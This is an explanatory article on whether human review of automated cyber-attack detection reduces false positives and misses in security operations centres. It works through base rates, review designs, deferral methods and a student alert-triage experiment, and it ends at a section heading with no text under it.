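# Human verification of automated cyber-attack detection: effects on false positives and false negatives

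## Alerts, detection errors and the three divisions of work between people and software

Organisations use software to monitor their computers and networks for signs of attack. Some of it compares activity with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, and some looks for departures from normal behaviour. Both methods produce alerts, which are notices that some activity may be an attack. The software's errors are either false positives, which are alerts about harmless activity, or false negatives (also called misses), which are real attacks it doesn't flag.

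Many organisations have people check the software's verdicts. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles its alerts, usually does this work. Verification is when a person checks a verdict the software has already given, and an override is when the person replaces that verdict with a different one. People commonly expect verification to reduce both false positives and false negatives. Whether it does depends a good deal on which verdicts reach a person and what information that person has that the software lacks.

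### From log record to investigation

A break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, shows the path an alert takes. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed it from the centre's alert logs and incident report in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024). At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a database server on which one username had no password, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it. Neither action set off an alert. The attacker then used the server to scan other machines, 250 of them within five seconds. The scan matched a rule, and the centre's network monitor raised its first alert at 03:44.

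A person then had to respond to the alert. About 1,100 more alerts followed on that server before an analyst recognised the incident at 07:11 and cut the server off. About an hour later, the team confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious. The snapshot of the server for forensic analysis came six weeks after that. As part of the same attack, the attacker had also scanned at least 35 of the centre's own machines, but a router that automatically blocks suspicious addresses stopped those scans without an analyst's involvement.

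Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found a similar process in each. Security tools raise alerts. A central system, usually a SIEM (security information and event management system), combines them with logs and background facts about the organisation, and an analyst decides what the result means. The analyst first triages the alert, either dismissing it or escalating it for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a common division of labour in which tier 1 analysts do the triage, tier 2 analysts investigate, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for attacks that nobody has flagged. A second layer of software may filter, rank and group the detectors' alerts before they reach tier 1.

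Analysts can take part at many points. They write the detection rules and set the thresholds before any alert exists. They then triage and investigate alerts, approve responses such as isolating a server, and can later review alerts that the software closed. An attack can be missed because the detector raises no alert, the filter suppresses the alert, or an analyst dismisses it. The detector raised no alert for the 03:42 connection, so even careful triage could not have caught it at the time.

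### Counting the errors

Set each verdict against the truth and there are four possible results.

| | Really an attack | Really harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judged an attack | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Judged harmless, or never flagged | False negative, or miss (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Four measures come out of the table:

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the system catches, TP / (TP + FN).
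- Precision is the share of items judged malicious that really are, TP / (TP + FP).
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items judged malicious, FP / (FP + TN).
- The base rate is the share of all items that are real attacks, (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

Recall and the false positive rate each use only one column of the table. Precision uses a row, which includes both attacks and harmless items, so it depends on how many there are of each. This dependence causes most of the difficulty in reading detection figures.

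Take a million logged events in a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. Suppose the detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. It flags 0.99 × 20, or about 20, of the malicious events. It also flags 0.001 × 999,980, or about 1,000, of the harmless ones. Precision is therefore about 20 in 1,020, or 2%. In general, with base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

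$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

When $b$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless $f$ is tiny too.

The scenario comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). A small site produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. Axelsson calculated that even with perfect recall, the false positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of alarms are real. At that rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. Grouping the records into 100,000 events of ten each doesn't improve precision. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it reduces false alarms from 1,000 to 100, but it also reduces true alarms from 20 to two, so precision is still 2%. A quarter of a century later, Ndichu and colleagues treat this base-rate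 constraint as a main cause of alert fatigue.

Because nearly all records are harmless, a verdict of "harmless" is nearly always right, even from a poor detector. If recall in the example fell to 50%, the detector would miss ten malicious records among the almost one million it passed. Misses are much harder to look for than false positives, because someone sampling the passed records at random would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one miss.

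Some writers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of harmless events that the detector flags, and others use it to mean the share of alerts that are false. In the example, the first figure is 0.1% and the second is 98%, for the same detector on the same day. Axelsson defines the term in the first sense but also uses it in the second, writing of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms.

The table also leaves out the alerts in a busy SOC that never get a verdict. Ndichu and colleagues measure these separately, as the uninvestigated rate. An uninvestigated alert has the same effect as a dismissed one. If the attack was real, the SOC has missed it, even though the detector correctly flagged it.

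### Correct alerts on legitimate activity

Many alerts that come to nothing are what Alahmadi and colleagues call benign triggers: the alert correctly matches its rule, but the activity behind it is legitimate. These are not detector mistakes in the ordinary sense. For example, an analyst told the researchers about a rule that flags outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. The rule works as designed, but many companies deliberately keep old Java versions running to support older systems, so it produces a large number of alerts that nobody will act on.

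The boundary between benign triggers and false positives is blurry. The same analyst had a customer whose shop sold a "drop table", presumably a side table that folds down. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so each sale set off the alert for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database. The text matched the rule, but nothing resembling an injection had taken place. One analyst might reasonably classify these alerts as benign triggers and another as false positives.

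Microsoft's guidance on labelling accurate but unimportant alerts varies by product. Its *Alert classification playbooks* provide a "benign true positive" label for alerts in one product, for cases such as an authorised penetration test (a staged attack ordered by the organisation itself), but only "true positive" and "false positive" for another. For a third product, Microsoft tells analysts to mark an accurate but unimportant alert as a true positive and then suppress it. Two SOCs with identical software and traffic could therefore report very different precision. Yang and colleagues also distinguish true attacks, which succeed, from attack attempts, which are malicious but fail. Precision therefore also depends on whether a failed password-guessing run counts as an attack.

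If the question is whether an attack is happening, a benign trigger that a person or software classifies as an attack is a false positive. The causes are still worth separating because their remedies differ. A better-written rule might prevent the alert about the furniture shop, but no rule can detect from the traffic alone that a company has chosen to keep using old Java. That takes knowledge of the organisation, and that knowledge is probably the best reason to expect a person to improve on the software's classification. But people don't always have it. Another analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a sudden surge in network diagnostic traffic that used up the team's time. The networking staff at the next desks couldn't explain it. The cause was a new security tool that nobody had told the SOC about.

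### Who decides

Systems divide the work between people and software in three broad ways.

| System | Who decides | Who can override | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Software | Nobody, on the individual case | No individual verdicts; perhaps summaries and audits |
| Hybrid | Software first, then a person on the verdicts that come up for review | The reviewer | Some or all verdicts, before they become final |
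| Assisted | A person | The question hardly arises, since the software only advises | Every alert in the queue, with ranking, context or advice |

The three divisions of work differ in what happens when no one is available to review an alert. In an assisted system, the alert waits for a person, while in a fully automated system, the software's verdict takes effect without review. A hybrid system can do either, depending on whether its designers required human approval first.

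Current products cover this range, and a single SOC may run several kinds at once. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes software that contains attacks on user accounts by itself when its confidence is high, so those cases are fully automated. *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) describes "AI workers" that investigate alerts and propose responses with supporting evidence, so a person could still reject a response.

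*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) divides the range more finely, into five levels of autonomy modelled on those used for self-driving cars. At Level 0, analysts read raw logs and work entirely by hand. Level 1 is an assisted system, in which software scores alerts and recommends steps while analysts decide. Level 2 is a hybrid, in which software prepares a response but waits for approval before a critical action, such as isolating an important server. At Level 3, the software deletes phishing emails and isolates infected machines on its own, and people step in when it reports uncertainty or something new. Level 3 is therefore a hybrid for the cases referred to people and supervised full automation for the rest. At Level 4, people handle only policy and periodic audits.

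The match is imperfect because the levels mostly grade actions, and a verdict of "harmless" calls for no action. In the same framework, software at Levels 2 and 3 also dismisses false positives automatically. A Level 2 system could therefore need approval to isolate a server but not to close an alert. Mohsin and colleagues want analysts to stay in the loop on those dismissals, but the level doesn't determine how many of them people read. That separate choice may matter most for misses, since a wrongly closed alert never generates a request for approval.

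The framework's mathematics has the same gap. It scores autonomy as

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T),$$

where $C$ is the complexity of the task, $R$ its risk, $T$ the analysts' trust in the software and the $\lambda$s are weights. Human involvement is then simply $H = 1 - A$. The software's record of past performance enters only as one ingredient of trust, and full trust ($T = 1$) gives full autonomy however risky the task. More to the point, $H$ is a single number. Two SOCs could each have people check half of all verdicts, one taking the alerts that the software called malicious and the other those it called harmless. They would get the same $H$ and could end up with opposite changes in their errors.

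### Which verdicts people check

Hybrids therefore need sorting by what they put in front of the reviewer.

| People review | Verdicts that stand unread | Errors a reviewer can correct | Errors a reviewer can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only positives | Everything judged harmless | False positives | Misses |
| Only negatives | Everything judged an attack | Misses | False positives |
| Everything | None | Both | Both |
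| Only uncertain cases | Confident verdicts of either kind | Both, among uncertain cases | Both, among uncertain cases |

Positive-only review is the natural design for saving labour, and Microsoft already sells it. According to the documentation for its Security Alert Triage Agent, the software classifies each supported alert by itself, closes those it judges to be false alarms, and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it judges an alert malicious. Analysts can read the agent's recorded reasoning and override its decision through a "Change classification" option, but the standard flow sends them only the positives. The ability to override a dismissal is of little use if nobody has a reason to look at the dismissed alert. Some of the alerts the agent handles are emails that employees have reported as suspicious, so it can dismiss one person's suspicion without a second person reviewing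 it.

Negative-only review suits a SOC that lets software block attacks immediately and has people search for what got through. The Illinois centre comes close to this arrangement. Its router blocks automatically on high-confidence signatures, and analysts handle the remaining alerts. However, nobody routinely checks the blocks, and Yang and colleagues found that benign activity had triggered some of them.

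When people review only the cases the software is uncertain about, they check those it is most likely to get wrong, provided that its confidence reliably indicates its accuracy. But the software may confidently classify an attack that resembles routine administration as harmless, and then no one reviews it.

In practice, reviewing "everything" means reviewing every alert. A reviewer who reads every verdict of the triage software still doesn't see events that triggered no alert, so the 03:42 connection would have gone unnoticed under all four patterns until the scanning began. Finding such events requires threat hunting or new detection rules, which are separate from verification.

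*AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (Sudhakaran and Kshetri, 2026) repeats an earlier review's claim that hybrid and assisted systems reduce both false positives and false negatives because people verify the output. Verification can reduce both only if reviewers tell attacks from harmless activity better than the software did on the cases they read, as an analyst who knows about the furniture shop can. Without that advantage, a reviewer who becomes quicker to dismiss alerts will remove false positives but add false negatives, and one who escalates whenever in doubt will remove false negatives but add false positives. Does human checking in practice reduce both errors, or does it trade one for the other?

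## What probability predicts when a person checks a machine's verdicts

Suppose the software has recall $D$ and false positive rate $F$, and a person then checks its verdicts and makes the final decisions. Four probabilities describe those decisions.

| | Software flagged it | Software cleared it |
|---|---|---|
| Really an attack | $a$: the person confirms the alert | $b$: the person rescues the miss |
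| Really harmless | $c$: the person confirms the false alarm | $e$: the person wrongly flags it |

The software flags a share $D$ of the attacks, and the person keeps a share $a$ of those. It misses the other $1-D$, and the person rescues a share $b$ of them. Harmless items go through the same two steps, so the final recall and false positive rate are

$$D' = Da + (1-D)b, \qquad F' = Fc + (1-F)e.$$

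Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, derived equations for false negatives when specialists read breast X-rays with a tool that marks suspicious features. They note that identical equations describe false positives.

Checking lowers misses only if the person rescues more attacks than they throw away:

$$(1-D)\,b > D\,(1-a).$$

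It lowers false positives only if the person throws out more false alarms than they create:

$$F\,(1-c) > (1-F)\,e.$$

A person can meet one condition and fail the other, so verification can reduce one type of error without reducing the other. Both conditions get harder to meet as the detector improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts to wrongly overturn. The table gives the share of missed attacks a person must catch to keep recall from falling.

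| Software's recall | Rescues needed if the person confirms 90% of real alerts | If the person confirms 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 95% | Impossible | 38% |
| 99% | Impossible | Impossible |

The condition for false positives can be stricter. The detector in the earlier example raises about 1,000 false alarms on a million events. An analyst who rejects 95% of them removes 950. If the same analyst also read the rest of the log and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000, that would add about 1,000 new false alarms, bringing the total to about 1,050, slightly more than the detector raised alone.

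Analysts don't read the whole log. The probabilities $b$ and $e$ are averages over every event the software cleared, and an unread event contributes zero to both. A team that samples 1% of cleared events at random can't get $b$ above 1%, however good its analysts are.

### When people see only the alerts

In positive-only review, $b$ and $e$ are both zero, so the formulas reduce to $D' = Da$ and $F' = Fc$. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, this kind of review can't raise recall, and it leaves recall unchanged only if the analyst never dismisses a real attack.

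Precision still improves, as long as the person confirms real alerts more often than false ones. In the million-event example, an analyst with $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.05$ passes on about 18 of the 20 flagged malicious events and 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones, which raises precision from 2% to 26%. But the expected number of missed malicious events also rises, from 0.2 to 2.2 a day. Anyone working downstream of that analyst will see far fewer false alerts but probably won't see the extra misses.

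Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement as a signal-detection problem in which an automatic alarm alerts an operator on a flight deck or in a power-plant control room. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses it for fraud detection, where a model screens the cases and people judge only the ones it flags because they don't have time for the rest.

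A SOC can get around the limit on recall by running its detector at a more sensitive setting and relying on people to remove false alerts. Suppose a strict setting has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a sensitive one has 95% and 1%. If the analyst above checks the sensitive setting's alerts, recall becomes 85.5% and the false positive rate 0.05%, both better than the strict setting without review. The review itself still lowers recall from 95% to 85.5%, and the analyst has roughly ten times as many alerts to read. So someone who compares the two whole systems could truthfully report that adding people reduced both errors, while someone who compares the verdicts before and after review would find that review increased misses.

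Final recall depends less on the detector when people also check some of the cleared items. It can also be written $b + D(a-b)$, so each extra point of machine recall adds $a-b$ points to the total, or the full $a$ if people never check cleared items. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a comparable result from a simulation of error checks on US food-benefit payments. When the AI flagged all the detectable errors, 21 jurisdictions reached the target with review of flagged cases alone, and 27 did with ordinary review of unflagged cases as well. When it flagged only 60% of them, the numbers fell to 17 and 25.

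In the same expression, final recall approaches its ceiling, $a$, as $D$ approaches 1. Strigini and colleagues likewise point out that once the X-ray tool marks every cancer, the only misses left are cancers that the reader looks at and dismisses, and improving the software further will not remove those.

### A model with too few analysts

So far the person has read either every alert or everything. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model a SOC whose analysts can read only some of the alerts. Three detectors watch the network, the individual computers and the industrial equipment, and the system raises an alert if any of them fires. If detector $i$ has recall $d_i$ and false positive rate $f_i$, and the detectors err independently, then

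$$D = 1 - \prod_i (1-d_i), \qquad F = 1 - \prod_i (1-f_i).$$

Each detector has a false positive rate of 5%, which makes $F = 1 - 0.95^3$, or 0.143. Recall comes to 0.984. With base rate $\pi$ (a new letter, since $b$ now means rescues), alerts arrive at rate $R = \pi D + (1-\pi)F$. If the analysts can handle $C$ alerts in the same time, they review a share $p = \min(1, C/R)$. The software acts by itself on every alert they don't reach. The final rates are

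$$D' = D\,[\,pa + (1-p)\,], \qquad F' = F\,[\,pc + (1-p)\,].$$

This is positive-only review again, applied to a fraction of the alerts. Aljumaily and colleagues set $a = 0.90$, $c = 0.05$ and a base rate of 2%, and their simulation produced these results:

| Share of alerts reviewed | Final recall | Final false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

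False alarms nearly vanish and recall falls by almost nine points. The numbers are illustrative and not calibrated to a real SOC, but the direction follows from the algebra whenever $a$ is below 1.

From this the paper concludes that human review has an "interior optimum", meaning that the best share to review lies somewhere between none and all, at a point set by the analyst's accuracy. The equations don't support that. Let a miss cost as much as $M$ false alarms. The expected cost per event, in units of one false alarm, is

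$$K(p) = M\pi\,(1-D') + (1-\pi)\,F',$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dK}{dp} = M\pi D(1-a) - (1-\pi)F(1-c).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $p$, so the cost is a straight line in the share reviewed. Its lowest point is therefore at one end. Reviewing nothing is best if the slope is positive, and reviewing everything is best if it is negative. Adding a fixed cost for each review changes the slope, but the line stays straight. If the SOC cares only about recall, the best share in this model is zero, rather than a mix of human and machine review. The paper does optimise a different quantity, the software's alert threshold, and that problem can have an interior solution.

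Which end wins depends on where the slope changes sign:

$$M^* = \frac{(1-\pi)\,F\,(1-c)}{\pi\,D\,(1-a)}.$$

At the 2% base rate, 100,000 events include 2,000 attacks. The software flags 1,968 of them, along with about 14,000 of the 98,000 harmless events. Full review dismisses about 13,300 of the false alarms and 197 of the real attacks, or about 68 false alarms for each attack lost. Ignoring review time, full review is worthwhile if a miss costs less than about 68 times as much as a false alarm. Otherwise, the SOC should let the software act on every alert without review. If each review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, the break-even ratio falls to about 60.

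Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, assume that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. That ratio is well below the threshold of 68, so it would make full review an easy choice. But their false alarm takes up an analyst's time, while a false alarm in the capacity model means that the software has acted on harmless activity, perhaps by cutting off a working server. A serious breach could easily cost more than 68 times as much as either kind of false alarm. The threshold also varies greatly with the inputs. It rises to about 1,380 with one attack per 1,000 events and everything else the same, and to about 680 with the original base rate and an analyst who confirms 99% of real alerts.

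### What would bend the line

The fall in recall depends on the assumption that the software acts successfully on every alert nobody reviews. If it acts successfully on only a share $u$ of them, recall becomes $D[pa + (1-p)u]$, and reviewing more alerts raises it whenever $a$ is greater than $u$. If unreviewed alerts sit in a queue until they expire, $u$ is zero, and moving from 12% to full review raises recall from about 11% to 89% with the same detectors and analysts. Aljumaily and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and say that a less reliable automatic response would favour more review.

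They also assume that the reviewed alerts are a random draw, and expect that reading the highest-scoring alerts first would improve the results. Their equations imply that it would make both results worse if the analyst is equally accurate on all alerts. High-scoring alerts contain more real attacks, so the analyst would risk dismissing more attacks and would clear fewer false alarms. When the software acts on unread alerts, people should spend their time on the alerts most likely to be false. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first makes sense in a SOC where nothing happens until someone reads the alert.

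If an analyst reviews ranked alerts from least to most suspicious, the best number to review is somewhere between none and all of them. Each further review is less likely to remove a false alarm and more likely to dismiss a real attack, so at some point it is better to stop.

Fatigue can also make it best to review only some of the alerts. Suppose the analyst confirms 98% of real alerts when reading only a few, and this rate falls steadily to 90% when reading all of them. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best share to review is about 30%. The best share would be zero if the rate were fixed at 90%, and 100% if it were fixed at 98%. A staff shortage, by contrast, only caps the share. If review helps at all, the team should review as many alerts as it can, and would benefit from more capacity.

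There is good reason to doubt that the four probabilities stay fixed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as software becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer, and human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. Improving $D$ could therefore lower $b$. The paper also notes that if applications to a review agency triple while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Strigini and colleagues point out that cancer affects less than 1% of the women screened, but trials include a much higher proportion of cancers to keep them reasonably short, and readers who expect to find something may behave differently. Using experimental values of $a$ and $b$ in these formulas for a real SOC carries the same risk.

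### People and software miss the same attacks

Analysts who catch 75% of attacks in general usually won't catch 75% of the ones the software missed, because those aren't a typical sample of attacks. Their overall catch rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of $b$.

Strigini and colleagues use a numerical example, with made-up but realistic values, to show how much difference this makes. They divide cancers into easy and difficult ones.

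| | Share of cancers | Tool misses | Reader catches it if the tool marked it ($a$) | Reader catches it if the tool missed it ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 86% | 82% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 60% | 10% |

Averaging the last column over all cancers gives a rescue rate of 75%. But the difficult cancers, a tenth of the total, make up 39% of the tool's misses. Averaging over just the cancers the tool misses gives $b$ = 54%.

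For the general case, let $m(x)$ be the chance that the software misses attack $x$, and $s(x)$ the chance that the person then misses it too. With $\bar{s}$ as the average of $s(x)$ over all attacks,

$$b = 1 - \bar{s} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, s)}{1-D}.$$

The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for the software tend to be hard for the person. Because it is divided by $1-D$, even a small positive covariance greatly reduces $b$ when the software misses few attacks. In the X-ray example, the reduction is 21 percentage points.

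In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses the same covariance to describe flaws that get past both the AI that writes code and the AI that tests it. Ghanem proposes measuring it as the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence would predict. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means the two tend to fail together. In the example above, the ratio is about 1.8. A SOC could estimate its own ratio by planting known attacks and recording which ones the software and the analysts miss. Aljumaily and colleagues leave covariance out of their model, but acknowledge that an attacker who gets past one detector may be well placed to get past the next. Their recall of 0.984 is therefore probably too high as well.

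Ghanem expects errors to be less correlated between a person and a model than between two models, since people learn by a different process from different data. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that pattern on 3,957 questions about matters such as deception and unsafe actions by AI systems. The correlation between the errors of human committees and those of language models was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. The raters were online workers, so the figure for security analysts could be quite different. Even a correlation of 0.41 is far from independence. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) also describes shared difficulties in medicine, where the breast lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

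In addition to the problem of shared difficulty, Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, even if the two would have made different mistakes separately. Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% when they saw candidate answers from the model. Ghanem's remedy is to have the person judge first and see the verdict afterwards. That is awkward in positive-only review, where the analyst knows the verdict because the alert has arrived. Hiding the verdict would mean mixing items the machine had cleared into the queue.

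Correlation reduces the number of attacks lost in positive-only review. If people and software find the same attacks easy, the alerts that reach an analyst are disproportionately easy ones, which raises $a$. Correlation hurts systems that rely on people to find what the software missed, because it lowers $b$. If an analyst judges every item without regard to the software's verdict, the gain in $a$ and the loss in $b$ cancel exactly, so final recall equals the analyst's own recall and the software contributes nothing to it.

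### Choosing which cases go to a person

Having a person review everything makes sense only if the person is better than the software overall. A person who is worse overall may still be better on some cases. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) explains the motivation for methods that divide cases between the two: models that match or beat human experts on average still make far more errors than usual on some inputs. This approach is commonly called learning to defer. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick describe a second model, called a rejector, that estimates whether the software or the person is more likely to be right about each case and assigns the case accordingly.

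Ideally, the rejector would defer a case to a person whenever the person's chance of error is lower than the software's, with misses weighted more heavily than false alarms. If people have time for only 100 cases, it would pick the 100 where they would improve most on the software's verdicts. *RADAMS* (2021) also models the operators' attention when selecting alerts.

Sending people the cases the software is unsure about is a cruder rule. It ignores whether the person would do any better on them. It is also easy to get the meaning of "unsure" wrong when the costs are lopsided. Chowdhury and Tanvir escalate an alert when its probability of being malicious is at least

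$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}},$$

where $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. With their ratio of ten to one, that is 9%. As a safety measure they also escalate any alert of "high uncertainty", which they define as a probability between 45% and 55%. Every such alert is already far above the 9% threshold, so the safety rule never does anything. The close calls are the ones near 9%.

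Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, compared two deferral rules in a simulated SOC. Four classifiers vote on an alert's severity, from "critical" down to "normal". The simple rule accepts the verdict if at least three agree and otherwise defers to an analyst. The adaptive rule is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, which adjusts what it defers as the analyst makes corrections. About 400 alerts arrived each hour for 12 simulated weeks, and one analyst had 48 minutes an hour to review the deferred ones. The errors on CICIDS2017, one of the two datasets, were as follows.

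| | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 3,007 | 2,068 |
| Simple deferral | 2,816 | 48 |
| Adaptive deferral | 3 | 992 |

Both rules reduced both kinds of error, but which alerts the analyst checked mattered at least as much as having an analyst check them. Under the simple rule, the analyst spent much of their time on harmless alerts, which nearly eliminated false positives but left almost all the misses. The adaptive rule sent the analyst more of the severe alerts and had the opposite effect.

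However, Jalalvand and colleagues used the datasets' correct labels in place of an analyst's judgement, which sets $a = b = 1$ and $c = e = 0$ on every deferred alert, so deferral could not have made a verdict worse. The error counts also cover only about a tenth of the alerts, the share that the adaptive scheme had time to process. The rest kept the classifiers' verdicts, and they included 37% of the critical alerts, on which the classifiers were right 62% of the time. Ndichu and colleagues caution that the simulated feedback and an unusual accuracy measure make the results hard to compare with other work.

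The system stores each validated alert and gives later matching alerts the same severity without further human review. If an analyst wrongly dismisses an attack, the system will also dismiss later alerts that match it.

Results with real people are much weaker. Shi and colleagues define "opportunity" as the share of questions that the person gets right and the model gets wrong, and "risk" as the share that the model gets right and the person gets wrong. For attacks alone, these are $(1-D)b$ and $D(1-a)$, the two sides of the condition for fewer misses. When unaided committees were paired with Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so always using the committees' answers would have lowered accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 62.5%. A perfect rejector would have raised it to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings, accuracy averaged 0.3 points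 below that of the better single source, even when the researchers chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

The rejectors failed because confidence was a weak predictor of error. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one only 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. Confidence-based routing also tends to keep people from reviewing confidently wrong answers, such as attacks that the software classifies as routine administration. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) suggests that no single ranking will find all such errors. On 74,909 alerts from working SOCs, its three methods for choosing which to escalate selected largely different groups.

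A more cautious approach limits the errors the software can make without human review. *Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026) sets two cut-offs from a sample of labelled alerts. The software escalates alerts above the upper cut-off, closes those below the lower one, and defers the rest to an analyst. If new alerts resemble the sample, the software will, on average, close no more than a set share of real threats and escalate no more than a set share of harmless alerts. With both limits at 1%, it automated 73.7% of decisions in a simulated SOC, closing 1.01% of real threats and escalating 0.99% of harmless alerts. About half of the deferred alerts were real threats, so the analyst would not be looking for something rare.

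The 1% limits cover only the alerts the software decides. If it defers a share $q$ of the threats and closes 1% of them, the final miss rate is $0.01 + q(1-a)$, with $a$ now measured on the hardest alerts. The method also defers the most alerts when the software performs worst. The researchers trained classifiers on one network dataset and tested them on another, resetting the cut-offs with labelled alerts from the new data. The worst-affected classifiers then deferred a larger share of alerts to an analyst, rising to between 79% and 99%. A team that can't read that many has to let some expire or let the software decide them, and the limits don't apply in either case.

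## Experiments on people sorting alerts without AI advice

Aljumaily and colleagues assumed an analyst who confirms 90% of real alerts and only 5% of false ones. Experiments suggest that beginners confirm a much smaller share of real alerts and a much larger share of false ones, at least for the kind of alert researchers have studied most closely.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, asked 52 people, mostly students at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, to act as junior analysts. Every alert concerned "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between logins. In one true alarm, someone logged in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, through an ordinary internet provider in each city. In a typical false alarm, a traveller was working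 in London while their phone still connected through its home network in Miami. A "Security Playbook" gave usual travel times, a level of concern for each city and advice on reading the alerts. Participants escalated each alert, dismissed it or answered "I don't know". Nobody told them how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

Each person judged 50 alerts, plus two dummy alerts used as attention checks. One group saw 25 real alerts and 25 false ones (50% false), and the other saw seven real alerts and 43 false ones (86% false). Layman and Roden dropped one person who failed an attention check, which left 25 people in the 50% group and 26 in the 86% group.

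| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Median recall | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean recall | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Mean precision | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Median time for all alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Mean share of alerts judged correctly | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The differences in precision and time, but not in recall, were statistically significant. Layman and Roden concluded that a detector with "only" 50% false alarms would make analysts significantly more accurate. But both groups judged about three-quarters of their alerts correctly (last row of the table), which is a reason to doubt this conclusion.

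### Recalculating the fall in precision

Since precision varies with the mix of alerts, a fair comparison applies the 50% group's accuracy to the 86% group's alerts.

With a mean recall of 0.78, the average person in the 50% group escalated 19.5 of the 25 real alerts. If those made up 80% of everything they escalated, they also escalated about 4.9 of the 25 false ones, a false positive rate of about 0.20. The same person facing seven real alerts and 43 false ones would have a precision of

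$$\frac{0.78 \times 7}{0.78 \times 7 + 0.195 \times 43} = 0.39.$$

The 86% group's actual mean was 0.42. So the mix of alerts accounts for the whole drop, and there is no sign that people judged any worse.

This is approximate, because averages over people don't combine exactly. Calculating from the share of correct answers instead gives a false positive rate of 0.28 and a predicted precision of 0.31, close to the 86% group's median of 0.33. The same method puts the 86% group's own false positive rate at about 0.23, slightly lower than the 50% group's. To keep precision at 0.80 with the same recall, the 86% group could have escalated only one or two of their 43 false alerts.

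The senior analyst still receives about two false escalations for every real one. But this ratio comes from the detector's output, and the people checking it did about as well as before. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.84 out of 5 on average, and their reported workloads didn't differ significantly.

The extra time is harder to interpret, because some of the 40% difference may reflect who was in each group. Layman and Roden describe the assignment to groups as random. But Roden's 2019 master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, which first reported the experiment, says a mistake in handing out the login slips put all 20 students from one security class in the 50% group. Most of the people who had volunteered individually ended up in the 86% group, and these volunteers took an average of 23.6 minutes, compared with 16.7 for all participants.

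### Whether more false alarms led to more misses

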